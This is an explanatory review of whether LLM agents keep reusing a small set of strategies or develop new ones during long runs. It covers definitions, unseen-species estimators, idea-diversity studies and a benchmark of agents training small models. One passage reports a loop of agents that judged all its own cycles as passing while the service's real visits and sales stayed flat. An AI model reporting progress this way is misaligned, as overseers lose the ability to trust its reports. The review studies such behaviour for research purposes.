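# Whether LLM agents repeat a fixed set of strategies or keep developing new ones during long interactions

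## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text. An LLM agent, or simply an agent, is an LLM working in a loop. It acts through tools or messages, receives the results, and acts again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools may be a command line, a web browser, a folder of files, or a channel to a person or another agent.

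LLM agents can now work for hours or days, taking hundreds or thousands of actions. The question is whether an agent keeps reusing a limited set of approaches or continues to find ones it has not used before. This is hard to answer partly because people mean quite different things when they say an agent is "going round in circles".

### What happens in a run

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the working folder and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the command, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message to the user instead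 of another tool call. The model keeps no memory between queries, so anything meant to influence its next action must be in the prompt.

A run is one continuous stretch of this activity, from the first prompt to the stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) says a run can end when the agent completes the task or reaches a bound such as a maximum number of turns, a time limit or a budget. Sometimes a model stops calling tools before either happens. The standard agent from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, then sends a stock message, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", with a reminder to submit an answer if the task is complete (UK AISI, *ReAct Agent*). The message doesn't suggest what to try next. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave his agents no task at all. His software called the model again after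 every response, and the model's closing note from one cycle became the input to the next.

A scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is the software that repeatedly prompts the model, runs its tools and stores its notes. The setup is the scaffold together with the prompts, the memory, the tools and the rule for keeping or discarding results. Engineers build scaffolds around guesses about what a model cannot do unaided, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that these guesses go out of date as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the scaffold. An agent's habits may therefore come from the model or from the scaffold, which may have been written for an older model.

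### Memory and chance

The prompt cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one query can hold, including both input and output. When a run fills the window, the scaffold can end the run (the default in UK AISI's agent), cut old messages, or compact the history by replacing it with a summary written by a model. Anthropic notes that a summary that leaves out too much can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later.

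Another remedy is persistent memory, which consists of notes, usually files, that the agent can write outside the context window during a run and read later, even after a reset or in a new run. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent that set its own tasks, with a buffer for the current run's messages and a file that lasted from run to run. The agent sometimes completed a task without recording it in the file, and then set itself the same task again in the next run.

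To produce each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The same prompt can thus give different outputs, and because each output becomes part of later prompts, a small early difference can make two runs very different. Szeider ran each of six models three times with the same system prompt. GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 each took the same general course in all three runs. Grok 4 took a different course each time, although he had set its temperature to zero, the least random setting.

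Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) show more clearly in *DeLoop* how chance and context together affect whether an agent repeats an action. They reconstructed 300 histories of an agent built on Qwen3-8B, each ending just before the agent's next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the record of the agent's latest completed tool call and one without it, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of the samples with the record and 48.8% of those without it. Repetition is therefore probabilistic, and the contents of the context window can greatly change its probability.

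So no single run shows everything an agent might do. An agent's repertoire is the set of strategies it shows, or would show with further runs, in a given setup.

### Strategy and execution

Suppose an agent has ten hours to raise a small language model's score on a mathematics test. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples. The score rises for a while and then stops. The agent can make execution changes, which are adjustments within an approach, such as changing the learning rate, cleaning up the examples or fixing a bug in the script. It can also change its strategy, the high-level choice of approach, by switching to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

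In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents on tasks of this kind and formally distinguished changes in strategy from changes in execution. They define a strategy *s* as a training algorithm, a data source and a sequence of training stages. The configuration *x* consists of hyperparameters (numerical settings such as the learning rate), data formatting and code details. An agent has changed strategy if any component of *s* differs between two successive training experiments. It has made an execution change if only *x* differs.

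The scheme also splits the shortfall of a run into two parts. Let V\* be the best score that any strategy could reach, V\*(s₁) the best score that the initial strategy could reach with ideal tuning, and V(τ) the best score in the actual run τ. For a run that never leaves its initial strategy,

V\* − V(τ) = [V\* − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − V(τ)].

In a hypothetical task, the best possible score is 85, the agent's initial strategy can score at most 70, and the run has reached 60. Tuning that strategy can gain at most 10 of the missing 25 points. The agent can't gain the other 15 without changing its strategy, no matter how long it runs.

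What counts as a separate strategy is partly a choice. Lim and colleagues treat training all of a model's weights and training only a small number of parameters as different default strategies. Under a coarser scheme that grouped both as "fine-tuning", the same records would contain fewer strategies.

### Four patterns and their opposite

An action loop is the repetition of the same failed or useless action. Chen and colleagues count one whenever an agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets the same result. In their example, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found as visited, so each search returned the same coordinates. A repeated call that returns something new, such as a second check on a job still in progress, does not count. *Improving Methodologies for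 Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) is stricter and requires the same call in at least three consecutive turns, while *OdysseyArena* (2026) applies the term more loosely to invalid operations that a model repeats despite negative feedback. All of these definitions concern single steps, so an agent can escape an action loop and still be following the same strategy.

Lock-in means staying with the first strategy chosen, whatever the results. If each letter stands for the strategy of one attempt, a locked-in run reads A A A A A A. The actions within such a run can all differ. The agent in the training example could try forty different learning rates and never consider anything except supervised fine-tuning. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes a plainer case, in which an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two partners, one better than the other. The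 agents typically committed to a partner within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. An agent that tried both partners and stayed with the better one would also show a long row of A's, but it would not be locked in, because it chose its partner based on results.

An agent is cycling when it rotates through strategies it has already used without adding new ones, as in A B C A B C. For example, an agent that keeps switching between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is cycling, though a casual observer could easily mistake this for exploration. Cycling is different from alternating between kinds of step. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes agents that oscillate between planning and exploring, but an agent can do both many times while following a single strategy.

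Saturation is a fall in the rate at which new strategies appear as a run, or a sample of runs, grows. In the sequence A B C A D B A C B A E, for example, new strategies appear further and further apart. Saturation doesn't prove that the total number of strategies is limited. The number of distinct strategies after *n* attempts might approach a constant *K*, or it might grow like the logarithm of *n*, in which case the rate of discovery keeps falling but the total has no limit. Over a short stretch, the two curves can look much the same. Saturation is also distinct from a plateau in performance, such as the flat success rates that *OdysseyArena* reports for most models after an initial phase of exploration. An agent can keep trying new strategies that all fail, or raise its score for hours by tuning a single strategy.

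A run that keeps adding strategies differs from all of these. Its sequence looks like A B C D E F, with new letters still appearing late. Strategies can also accumulate outside a single run. *Strategist* (2026) describes a system whose shared library of strategy components grows with every task. Whether a strategy counts as new depends on what it is compared with. Reinforcement learning, for example, may be new in one run but common in other runs of the same model and long familiar to human researchers.

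### Three answers

One view is that training gives the model a fixed, limited set of strategies, which a longer run can only reuse. If so, the number of distinct strategies should level off as the run continues, and repeated runs should produce much the same set. New prompts or better notes would change which strategies appear and how often, but would add few from outside the set.

The opposite view is that agents keep developing strategies because each result adds something new to the context, so they can build on one discovery to make another. If this is right, the number of different strategies should keep rising late in a run. Stronger evidence would be late strategies that depend on earlier results and do not appear in short fresh runs, however many are sampled.

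The remaining view is that the same model will repeat itself under one setup of prompts, memory and selection and diversify under another, so neither "fixed" nor "growing" describes the model itself. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) takes a general position of this kind, calling the model a substrate that "enables but does not determine" behaviour. If this also holds for strategies, changing the setup around the same model should markedly alter how the count of strategies grows, and changing the model within the same setup should have less effect.

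These views partly overlap. Someone who thinks an agent's set of strategies is fixed can accept that a poor setup hides most of them. The disagreement is over whether any setup can lead the model to strategies it could not have produced in a fresh run, no matter how many attempts it had.

### Why it matters for long runs

A person who reads every reply and types the next request can notice a stale approach and suggest another, but in runs that last for days, often nobody is there to do this. According to Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, the agency Monks lets coding agents work alone for 36 to 48 hours, and for several days on large projects. The value of the second day depends on whether the agent finds new approaches or only refines the ones it has. The question also matters for safety checks, because a few hours of observation can show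 most of what an agent will do in a week if it draws on a small, stable set of strategies, but much less about the end of a long run if it keeps developing new ones.

An agent's own reports may be a poor guide to whether it is repeating strategies or developing new ones. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a consumer web service that ran a loop of agents for about six weeks, or 61 cycles. The loop evaluated its own work, and a cycle passed if it produced a new "analytical frame". All 57 cycles evaluated this way passed, but the service's recorded visits, sign-ups and payments were zero or flat during that time. After an outside check began judging cycles by real-world results, the next ones shifted from analysis to shipping. This was a single case without a control, and the paper presents it only as motivation for its experiments.

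## How to tell repetition from a new strategy

### Must a finite model repeat itself?

The finite size of a model's vocabulary and context window doesn't settle whether an agent will keep developing new strategies. These limits allow only finitely many different contexts, and a process with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself. But this argument requires conditions that agents rarely meet, and even when they do, the conclusion is too weak to matter.

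A model must eventually repeat itself in a closed run, where only its own output enters the window, if the software always picks the most likely token and drops the oldest token to make room for each new one. Under these conditions, each full window determines the next. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of L tokens, there are V^L different full windows, so at least two of the first V^L + 1 must be identical. After the second of them, the model repeats whatever followed the first. For example, with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are eight different full windows. A toy model that always outputs the opposite of the oldest token in its window goes from 000 to 001, 011, 111, 110, 100 and back to 000, and repeats these six windows forever.

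If the software draws tokens at random, the current window determines only the probability of each possible next window, and the process is a finite Markov chain. It need not fall into a cycle, but an endless run does end up in a set of states, possibly an enormous one, that it visits again and again. In principle a model gives every token some probability above zero, so unless the software rules out unlikely tokens, an endless run would eventually produce every text that fits in the window, including a description of every strategy that can be written in L tokens. Such a process is finite, but few people would call its repertoire limited.

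The bound is also too large for any real run to reach. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000,000, V^L is 10^5,000,000, whereas an agent producing 100 tokens a second for a week would generate about 60 million tokens. The guaranteed repeat therefore can't explain why real agents sometimes loop within a few steps.

Tool results, web pages and user messages enter an agent's context window from outside, so the current window doesn't determine the next one, or even the probabilities of what it will contain. An agent that writes to files also has a larger state, made up of the window and the files. A gigabyte of storage can be filled in about 10 to the power of 2.4 billion different ways, and if someone keeps adding storage, the number of possible states has no finite limit.

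Removing the limit doesn't prove that agents develop new strategies, though. An agent could read a number from a file, add one and write the result back, forever. The agent and its file would never return to an earlier state, yet the agent would do the same thing every time. An agent that printed random characters would hardly ever repeat itself either, but that wouldn't mean it had a growing set of strategies. Because strategies can recur even when exact states don't, an observer who wants to study strategies has to decide which actions count as the same one.

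### How finely to sort

Whether an agent appears to repeat strategies or develop new ones can depend on how broadly a strategy is defined. The broadest definition gives every agent one strategy, attempting the task, while the narrowest counts any action that differs by a character as new. Most disputes involve definitions between these extremes, where the choice is less obvious but still affects the answer.

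Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give an example with product ideas. They asked 99 people for ten fitness products each, and made the same request to GPT-4o in 99 separate sessions. They then assigned each idea one of nine industry contexts, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms. The people's ideas covered all 28 of these categories and the model's covered 23. The gap was much wider when they counted combinations of the three in the same ideas, such as a wearable that makes cardio training more fun: the people had 208 and the model had 89. Because the people's ideas already covered every category, the category count also couldn't have shown any further variety in them.

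It is sensible to fix the categories before reading an agent's records and to report the number of strategies at two levels of detail. It also helps to choose a level that matters for the task. There is good reason to treat two approaches as different strategies if one of them, even when perfectly tuned, could never reach the score that the other allows.

#### Fixed lists

A fixed list of categories creates a more basic problem, because a strategy that isn't on the list can't appear in the results. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The team wanted to know which of four classical strategies best described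 each agent's play:

- always cooperate
- always defect
- tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move
- win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one

They generated artificial games with these four rules, some with random errors in 5% of the moves, and trained several classifiers to recognise the rule behind a game. The best, a neural network designed for sequences, was right about 94% of the time on the games with errors. They then applied it to games played by language models and analysed the cases in which it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common strategy for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common strategy was to always cooperate (31.7%), and Mistral Large used all four strategies fairly evenly.

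These percentages can show differences between models, but not how many strategies the models have, because the classifier has to divide its probability among four labels whatever the game looks like. A complete rule for ten rounds specifies a move for every possible sequence of the opponent's earlier moves, or 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 moves in total. There are 2^1,023 such rules even without any randomness, far more than four labels can distinguish.

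Huynh and colleagues recognise part of this problem and separately analyse games with a top probability of 0.9 or less, since these might contain a new kind of behaviour. Such games might also contain mixtures of known strategies or inconsistent play, and the score alone can't distinguish between these possibilities. Some new strategies could also score above 0.9 and be missed. For example, an agent might cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last because there will be no chance to retaliate. A classifier that has learned to tolerate occasional errors may treat this as constant cooperation with one mistake. This is plausible because cooperation collapsed towards the end of a three-player game about contributions to a common pool, in which the same team told agents the number of rounds in advance.

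Ten rounds can also be too few to tell the listed strategies apart. If both players cooperate throughout, the game fits "always cooperate", "tit-for-tat" and "win-stay, lose-shift" equally well. The team therefore added fixed rules that gave a game every label consistent with its moves. An observer of working agents needs similar rules, along with an "other" category that someone reviews.

#### Text similarity

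Researchers with thousands of texts often sort them with software. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, which the researchers treat as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the texts are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If two texts score above a chosen threshold, the researchers count them as the same idea.

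Similarity scores can mislead in both directions. Deng and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.37 between two people's suggestions to eat more fruit, because the wording differed. Two ideas from a language model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. An agent that described its old approach in new words could therefore appear to have changed strategy, while a real change could be missed if the agent reported it in a standard format.

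How much this distorts the results is less clear. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared 200 product ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4 and found the model's ideas more alike. They then had a language model rewrite all 400 in a common style. Between 80% and 90% of the difference remained, so wording accounted for only a small part of it. Deng and colleagues, however, found that the gap between people and GPT-4o was two to three times as large when measured by text similarity as when measured by their categories. Both findings can be right, because a rewrite changes the style but keeps product features such as sensors and companion apps. Whether two products with the same features count as one idea or two again depends on how finely the ideas are sorted.

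### Estimating strategies that have not appeared yet

Even with good categories, a sample of runs usually contains fewer strategies than the agent could show. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they missed in a forest. Their methods also work for agents if the observations are independent, as when each comes from a fresh run.

#### Mark and recapture

To estimate the number of fish in a pond, an ecologist can catch some, mark them, throw them back and see how often marked fish turn up later. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, applied this reasoning to GPT-4's ideas for products that college students might buy for under $50. Suppose there are T possible ideas, all equally likely, and that u different ones have appeared after N draws. The chance that the next draw is new is (T − u)/T, so u grows at the rate 1 − u/T. It follows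 that

u = T(1 − e^(−N/T)).

The paper writes this as u = (1/a)(1 − e^(−aN)), where 1/a is the total T. Given N and u, one can solve for T.

The team had GPT-4 (gpt4-1106-preview) produce around 1,200 ideas in one session, repeated this five times for each of two prompts, and averaged the results. They counted an idea as a repeat if its similarity to any earlier one was at least 0.8. With the basic prompt, 13.8% of the ideas were repeats, and the estimated total of distinct ideas was about 3,700. The other prompt had the model draft short titles and revise them to be bolder and more different. Repeats fell to 11.7%, and the estimated total rose to about 4,700. As a check, T = 4,700 and N = 1,200 give u ≈ 1,059, or 11.8% repeats.

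The estimate doesn't show that GPT-4 has exactly 3,700 ideas of this kind, or even that the number is finite. The formula assumes a finite total and will produce one from any sample with repeats. It also assumes that all ideas are equally likely, which they aren't. In a mixed sample of about 1,200 ideas from the team's various prompts, a collapsible laundry hamper appeared 30 times, while each of 3,700 equally likely ideas would appear about 0.3 times on average. When a few common ideas produce most of the repeats, the formula's total is too low.

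A lower similarity threshold would have produced more repeats and a smaller total. For example, a gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion scored 0.74 and counted as two ideas, although the team described them as almost identical. The draws also weren't independent, because all the earlier ideas stayed in the context. Meincke and colleagues present the totals mainly as a way to compare prompts, each with its own limit, and the totals are more useful for that.

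#### The chance that the next run shows something new

It is easier to estimate how likely the next observation is to be new than to estimate the total. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is

P(new) ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. To see why it works, imagine shuffling the observations and looking at whichever comes last. It is new at that point only if its type appears nowhere else in the sample. Exactly f₁ of the n observations have this property, so the chance is f₁/n.

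Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, describe a formula by Good and Toulmin that looks further ahead. If fᵢ types have appeared exactly i times, and one is about to collect t times as many observations again, the expected number of new types is

t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

For a single further observation, t is 1/n, and the first term is the Good–Turing estimate. In the classic example, the naturalist Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and the formula predicts 75 new species in another two years. The formula becomes unstable when t is greater than 1. Orlitsky and colleagues developed versions that can predict further, up to a multiple of the original sample that grows like log n, and proved that no method can predict much further for every distribution.

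#### A minimum for the total

A further estimator, which Chao proposed in 1984 and which ecologists call Chao1, uses the types seen once and twice to estimate how many have not appeared at all:

unseen types ≈ f₁²/(2f₂).

The idea is that a sample with many types seen once and few seen twice has probably missed a lot. Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator*, set out the mathematics. If a type appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, it has a chance e^(−λ) of appearing zero times, λe^(−λ) of appearing once and λ²e^(−λ)/2 of appearing twice. After adding these up over all types, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

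E[f₀] ≥ E[f₁]²/(2E[f₂]),

where f₀ is the number of unseen types and E stands for the expected value. The two sides are equal when all types are equally likely. Otherwise there are more unseen types than the right-hand side suggests, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

Suppose someone runs an agent on the same task 200 times and records the first strategy in each run. Twelve strategies appear, three of them once and two of them twice. The chance that the next run opens with a new strategy is about 3/200, or 1.5%. Chao1 estimates 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 unseen strategies, for a total of about 14. If the other seven strategies appeared at least five times each, the Good–Toulmin formula predicts roughly one new strategy in the next 100 runs. These estimates are rough because they depend on a few rare strategies. If one more strategy had appeared only once, the 1.5% estimate would be 2%.

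The estimate of the total number of strategies is much less reliable than the estimate of the chance of seeing a new one. Suppose the agent also has a thousand rare strategies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of opening a run. The probability that none of them appears in 200 runs is about 82%. In that case, the observer would have the same data and the same estimate of 14, though the true number is over a thousand. Rajaraman and colleagues call the general problem ill-posed for this reason, and theorists usually make it solvable by assuming that no type has a probability below some known minimum. Nobody knows such a minimum for an agent's strategies. A sample of fresh runs can therefore support the claim that new strategies are rare in this setup, but not the claim that none remain.

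Runs often contain more than one strategy. An observer can then count how many runs each strategy appears in, ignoring repeats within a run. If f₁ is the number of strategies that appear in exactly one of the n runs, then f₁/n estimates the number of new strategies in the next run.

### Reading a single run

Applying the same formulas to the steps of one long run would take much less compute than 200 runs, but the estimates can be much too high or much too low because each step depends on the earlier steps in the agent's context.

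If an agent locks in and uses strategy A for 200 steps, no strategy appears exactly once, so Good–Turing estimates a zero chance that the next strategy will be new, even though 200 fresh runs might show twelve strategies. The estimate is wrong in the opposite direction for an agent that works through a list of twelve strategies without repeating any. After step twelve, every strategy has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next will be new is 100%, although the list has run out. Chao1 is undefined in this case because no strategy has appeared twice and the formula would divide by zero.

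The order of the steps can still be informative. Here are three invented runs of 16 attempts, with a letter for the strategy of each attempt:

- Cycle: A B C D A B C D A B C D A B C D
- Random draws from four strategies: A C A B B D A C C B D D A B A C
- Growth: A B A C B D D E C F E G F H G I

The table shows how many different strategies each run has used so far. The last row gives the average for random draws from twelve equally likely strategies.

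| Run | After 4 | After 8 | After 12 | After 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Random draws from four | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Growth | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Average for random draws from twelve | 3.5 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 9.0 |

The cycle and the random draws both stop at four strategies, so telling them apart requires looking at the order of the letters. In the cycle, B always comes after A, but in the random run, sometimes C follows A and sometimes B does. After its first four letters, the cycle continues in perfect order for twelve more. Random draws from four strategies would do that about once in 17 million attempts.

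Growth is harder to establish. The third run's count is close to what an agent picking at random from a fixed set of twelve strategies would produce, even though the run looks quite different from the first two. A longer run would make the difference clearer. After 48 attempts, the random agent would have used 11.8 strategies on average, while the third run would have reached about 25 if it kept growing at the same pace. Real agents are harder to judge because they favour some strategies over others, so the rare ones in a fixed set can keep appearing for the first time late in a run.

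The observer can also check whether strategies F to I appear as opening moves in fresh runs. If they do, the agent in the long run has probably just reached less common strategies in the same repertoire. If one of them never appears in 200 fresh runs, its chance of opening such a run is probably below 1.5%, since a strategy with that chance would be absent from all 200 only about 5% of the time. The observer can then check whether the agent needed an earlier result to arrive at that strategy. If it did, growth is the more likely explanation.

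### What happens in large pools of ideas

Researchers have used several of these measures on lists of ideas from language models. These lists are an easier case than a working agent's strategies, because nobody tries the ideas and the model gets no feedback on whether they work. Researchers can therefore use the lists to study how varied a model's suggestions are and how earlier suggestions affect later ones, but not whether feedback would lead the model to new ideas.

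In an early study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics. The prompt listed the titles of all its earlier ideas and told it to avoid repeating them. After the researchers removed every idea with a similarity of 0.8 or more to another, only about 5% remained, or about 200 per topic. Yet expert reviewers judged a selection of the agent's ideas to be more novel than ideas from human researchers, so a model can repeat itself heavily and still produce ideas that differ from what people propose.

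If the estimate of 3,700 for GPT-4's product ideas is roughly right, 4,000 draws should contain about 2,400 different ideas, 12 times as many as Si and colleagues found. Some of the difference may come from the models or from the narrower topics. But the two counts can't be compared directly, because the teams used different embedding models on different kinds of text, and a score of 0.8 from one may not mean the same as a score of 0.8 from the other.

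Terwiesch and colleagues avoided this by comparing many models on one task with one measure. They again asked for products for students and defined the diversity of a pool of 100 ideas as one minus the average similarity between pairs. The students scored 0.773. GPT-4 Turbo came closest at 0.756, followed by Gemini Pro 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 at 0.752. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 0.682, GPT-4o 0.679 and the original GPT-4 0.585. The reasoning model o3-mini came last with 0.495, because a disproportionate number of its ideas were about desk organisers. The newest of these models dates from February 2025. Most did better than the original GPT-4, but diversity didn't rise consistently with release date. A pool of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, which was not significantly different from the students' score.

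When the same team had GPT-4o produce each idea in a separate session instead of in one long list, diversity fell from 0.679 to 0.452. In a long list, the model has its earlier ideas in context and can avoid them, while in fresh sessions it tends to start from the same few ideas. This is direct evidence that successive ideas in one session aren't independent draws, and here the dependence increases variety. It doesn't prove that the long list contains ideas that fresh sessions couldn't produce, since the model may just be giving suggestions that were less likely to come first.

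Deng and colleagues separately measured the variety of first ideas across sessions and the variety added within each session. For the first measure, they repeatedly drew groups of ten people or ten GPT-4o sessions and looked only at the first idea from each. The people's first ideas covered 14.3 of the 28 categories on average, and GPT-4o's covered 8.7. For the second, they counted how many new categories each further idea added. People added 1.020 per idea and GPT-4o added 1.023, out of a maximum of 3. GPT-4o's sessions therefore broadened about as quickly as people's did, but their starting points were much more alike.

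The newer model gpt-5.6-sol varied its starting points less than GPT-4o, with first ideas that covered only 4.2 categories, and it did no better within a session. Terwiesch and colleagues found that most later models improved on GPT-4, but they measured ideas from long lists, while this result concerns the first idea in separate sessions. A model could improve on one and get worse on the other. Someone who starts ten copies of an agent on the same task could therefore get similar openings, though this evidence comes from product ideas, which differ from the strategies of a working agent.

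Changing the prompt made the same model's pool of ideas much more varied. When Deng and colleagues gave each GPT-4o session a randomly chosen persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the number of category combinations rose from 89 to 208, the same as for people. The personas varied the starting points but slowed the growth within each session to 0.875 categories per idea. The team then added instructions to draft short ideas and revise them to be more distinct. With these instructions, 83 sessions produced 240 combinations, compared with 196 from 83 people given the ordinary instructions. The 89 combinations in the first experiment therefore came from one model in one setup and were not a limit on what the model could suggest.

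Larger samples also came closer to the students' ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance (one minus similarity) from each of the 200 student ideas to the nearest GPT-4o idea. As the model's pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling at 1,000. The distance for the student idea that was hardest to match fell more slowly, from 0.762 to 0.711. Some of the students' ideas may thus be very unlikely to come from the model, but a sample of 1,000 isn't enough to tell whether the model could ever produce them.

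Asking for change doesn't necessarily produce variety. In one experiment, the team gave GPT-4o a pool of 100 ideas and told it to make each one bolder, then had it do the same with the results. The final pool had a diversity of 0.575, well below the 0.679 of the model's ordinary lists. The model had changed every idea, but many of the changes were alike, such as giving a large number of the products a scent.

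## Evidence that working agents keep to one strategy

The best support for the view that agents have a fixed set of strategies comes from studies of agents doing machine-learning work. These agents get a score after most attempts and have hours to act on it, unlike a model that lists product ideas. In the largest study, they hardly ever left the strategy they started with, even when it scored close to zero.

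### The first strategy usually lasts

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent ten hours and one graphics processor to raise a small language model's score on a test. The study used four models and seven tests, which covered mathematics, programming, science, function calls, medical advice and creative writing. The agents had web access but no starter code or training data. They could use any training method, as long as they didn't train on the test questions or submit a different model. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's coding scaffold Claude Code, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that the models' own developers had trained scored 51.1%, so the agents had plenty of room to improve.

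Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 runs on this benchmark, from 20 combinations of model and scaffold. They counted an experiment only when a command started to change the small model's weights. Of these runs, 900 contained at least one experiment, with 5,111 experiments in total. Scripts and a language model labelled each experiment's strategy, and the researchers reviewed the labels. The possible algorithms were supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of all the weights, fine-tuning of a small set of weights, reinforcement learning (RL), training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training on a stronger model's outputs. The data could be curated, self-generated or mixed.

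For a run τ with T experiments, the switch rate is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the strategy differs:

ρ(τ) = (number of t < T with sₜ₊₁ ≠ sₜ) / (T − 1).

A run with the sequence A A A B B has one change in four pairs, so its switch rate is 25%. For a group of runs, the team divided the total number of changes by the total number of pairs. They also measured how strongly an agent *a* favours one opening, which they call its default-strategy concentration:

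κₐ = maxₛ Pr(s₁ = s | a).

This is the share of the agent's runs that begin with its most common first strategy.

Across all runs, the strategy changed in 74 of 3,557 pairs, or 2.1%. The table gives the results by scaffold. The middle column covers the 814 runs in which the team could identify the first strategy.

| Scaffold | Most common first strategy | Strategy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SFT of all weights, 166 of 231 (71.9%) | 54 of 1,203 (4.5%) |
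| Codex CLI | Fine-tuning of few weights, 274 of 306 (89.5%) | 15 of 943 (1.6%) |
| OpenCode | SFT of all weights, 184 of 277 (66.4%) | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) |

The first choice depended more on the agent than on the task. In all 28 combinations of model and test, Claude Code was more likely than Codex CLI to train all the weights, and Codex CLI was more likely to train only a few. It is less clear whether these habits come from the language model or the scaffold, because Claude Code mostly ran Anthropic's models and Codex CLI ran OpenAI's.

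The 2.1% figure is probably a little low, because Lim and colleagues could identify the data source in only 1,801 of the 4,344 experiments where this part of the strategy applied. That left 1,401 pairs to compare, and the data source changed in 38 of them (2.7%). With the 35 changes of algorithm (1.0% of all pairs) and the single change of training stages added, the rate is still below 4%.

At most 55 of the 900 runs contained any change. The 35 changes of algorithm all occurred in 16 runs, and the total reaches 55 only if each of the other changes occurred in a separate run. Eleven of the 16 runs switched algorithm at least twice, and 15 of the 35 changes went back to SFT. A few runs may therefore have cycled between strategies, but nearly all the others kept to one throughout (A A A A).

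Claude Code's agents averaged 86% on the function-calling test, so they had little reason to switch strategies, and they never did. Agents had more reason to switch on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test where average scores were between 1% and 5%. Yet Claude Code changed strategy in only 10.6% of pairs, Codex CLI in 2.5% and OpenCode in 0.5%. These agents kept adjusting learning rates and prompt formats within a method that was barely working.

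Limited time may partly explain the low switch rate. A training experiment can take hours, and the 900 runs averaged fewer than six experiments each. In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 started training on about 200,000 examples, and the command timed out after nearly six hours. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and kept the same method. A careful human engineer might have done the same. The benchmark has no human runs for comparison, so we can't tell from the switch rate alone how often an agent should have switched.

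### What might make an agent switch

Lim and colleagues then investigated why agents keep to one strategy. They had Opus 4.6 in Claude Code train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for three tests of increasing difficulty: GSM8K (school-level word problems), HumanEval (short Python functions) and AIME 2025. Each run again had ten hours, but now with four GPUs. The team ran each main condition three times.

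#### More experience

An agent might keep using a failing method because it has lost track of earlier results or doesn't know what else to try. The team therefore added three aids: a journal that kept plans, results and lessons throughout the run, a library of advice condensed from 908 documents about training software, and a second agent that examined trained models and suggested what to do next.

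These aids improved execution. The average score rose from 64.7% to 77.3% on GSM8K and from 32.0% to 62.8% on HumanEval. Across the three tests, the agent closed 75.1% of the gap between the original model and its developer's trained version, compared with 48.6% without the aids. But the agent's choice of strategy didn't change. The team closely examined one run per test. In those runs, the agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy.

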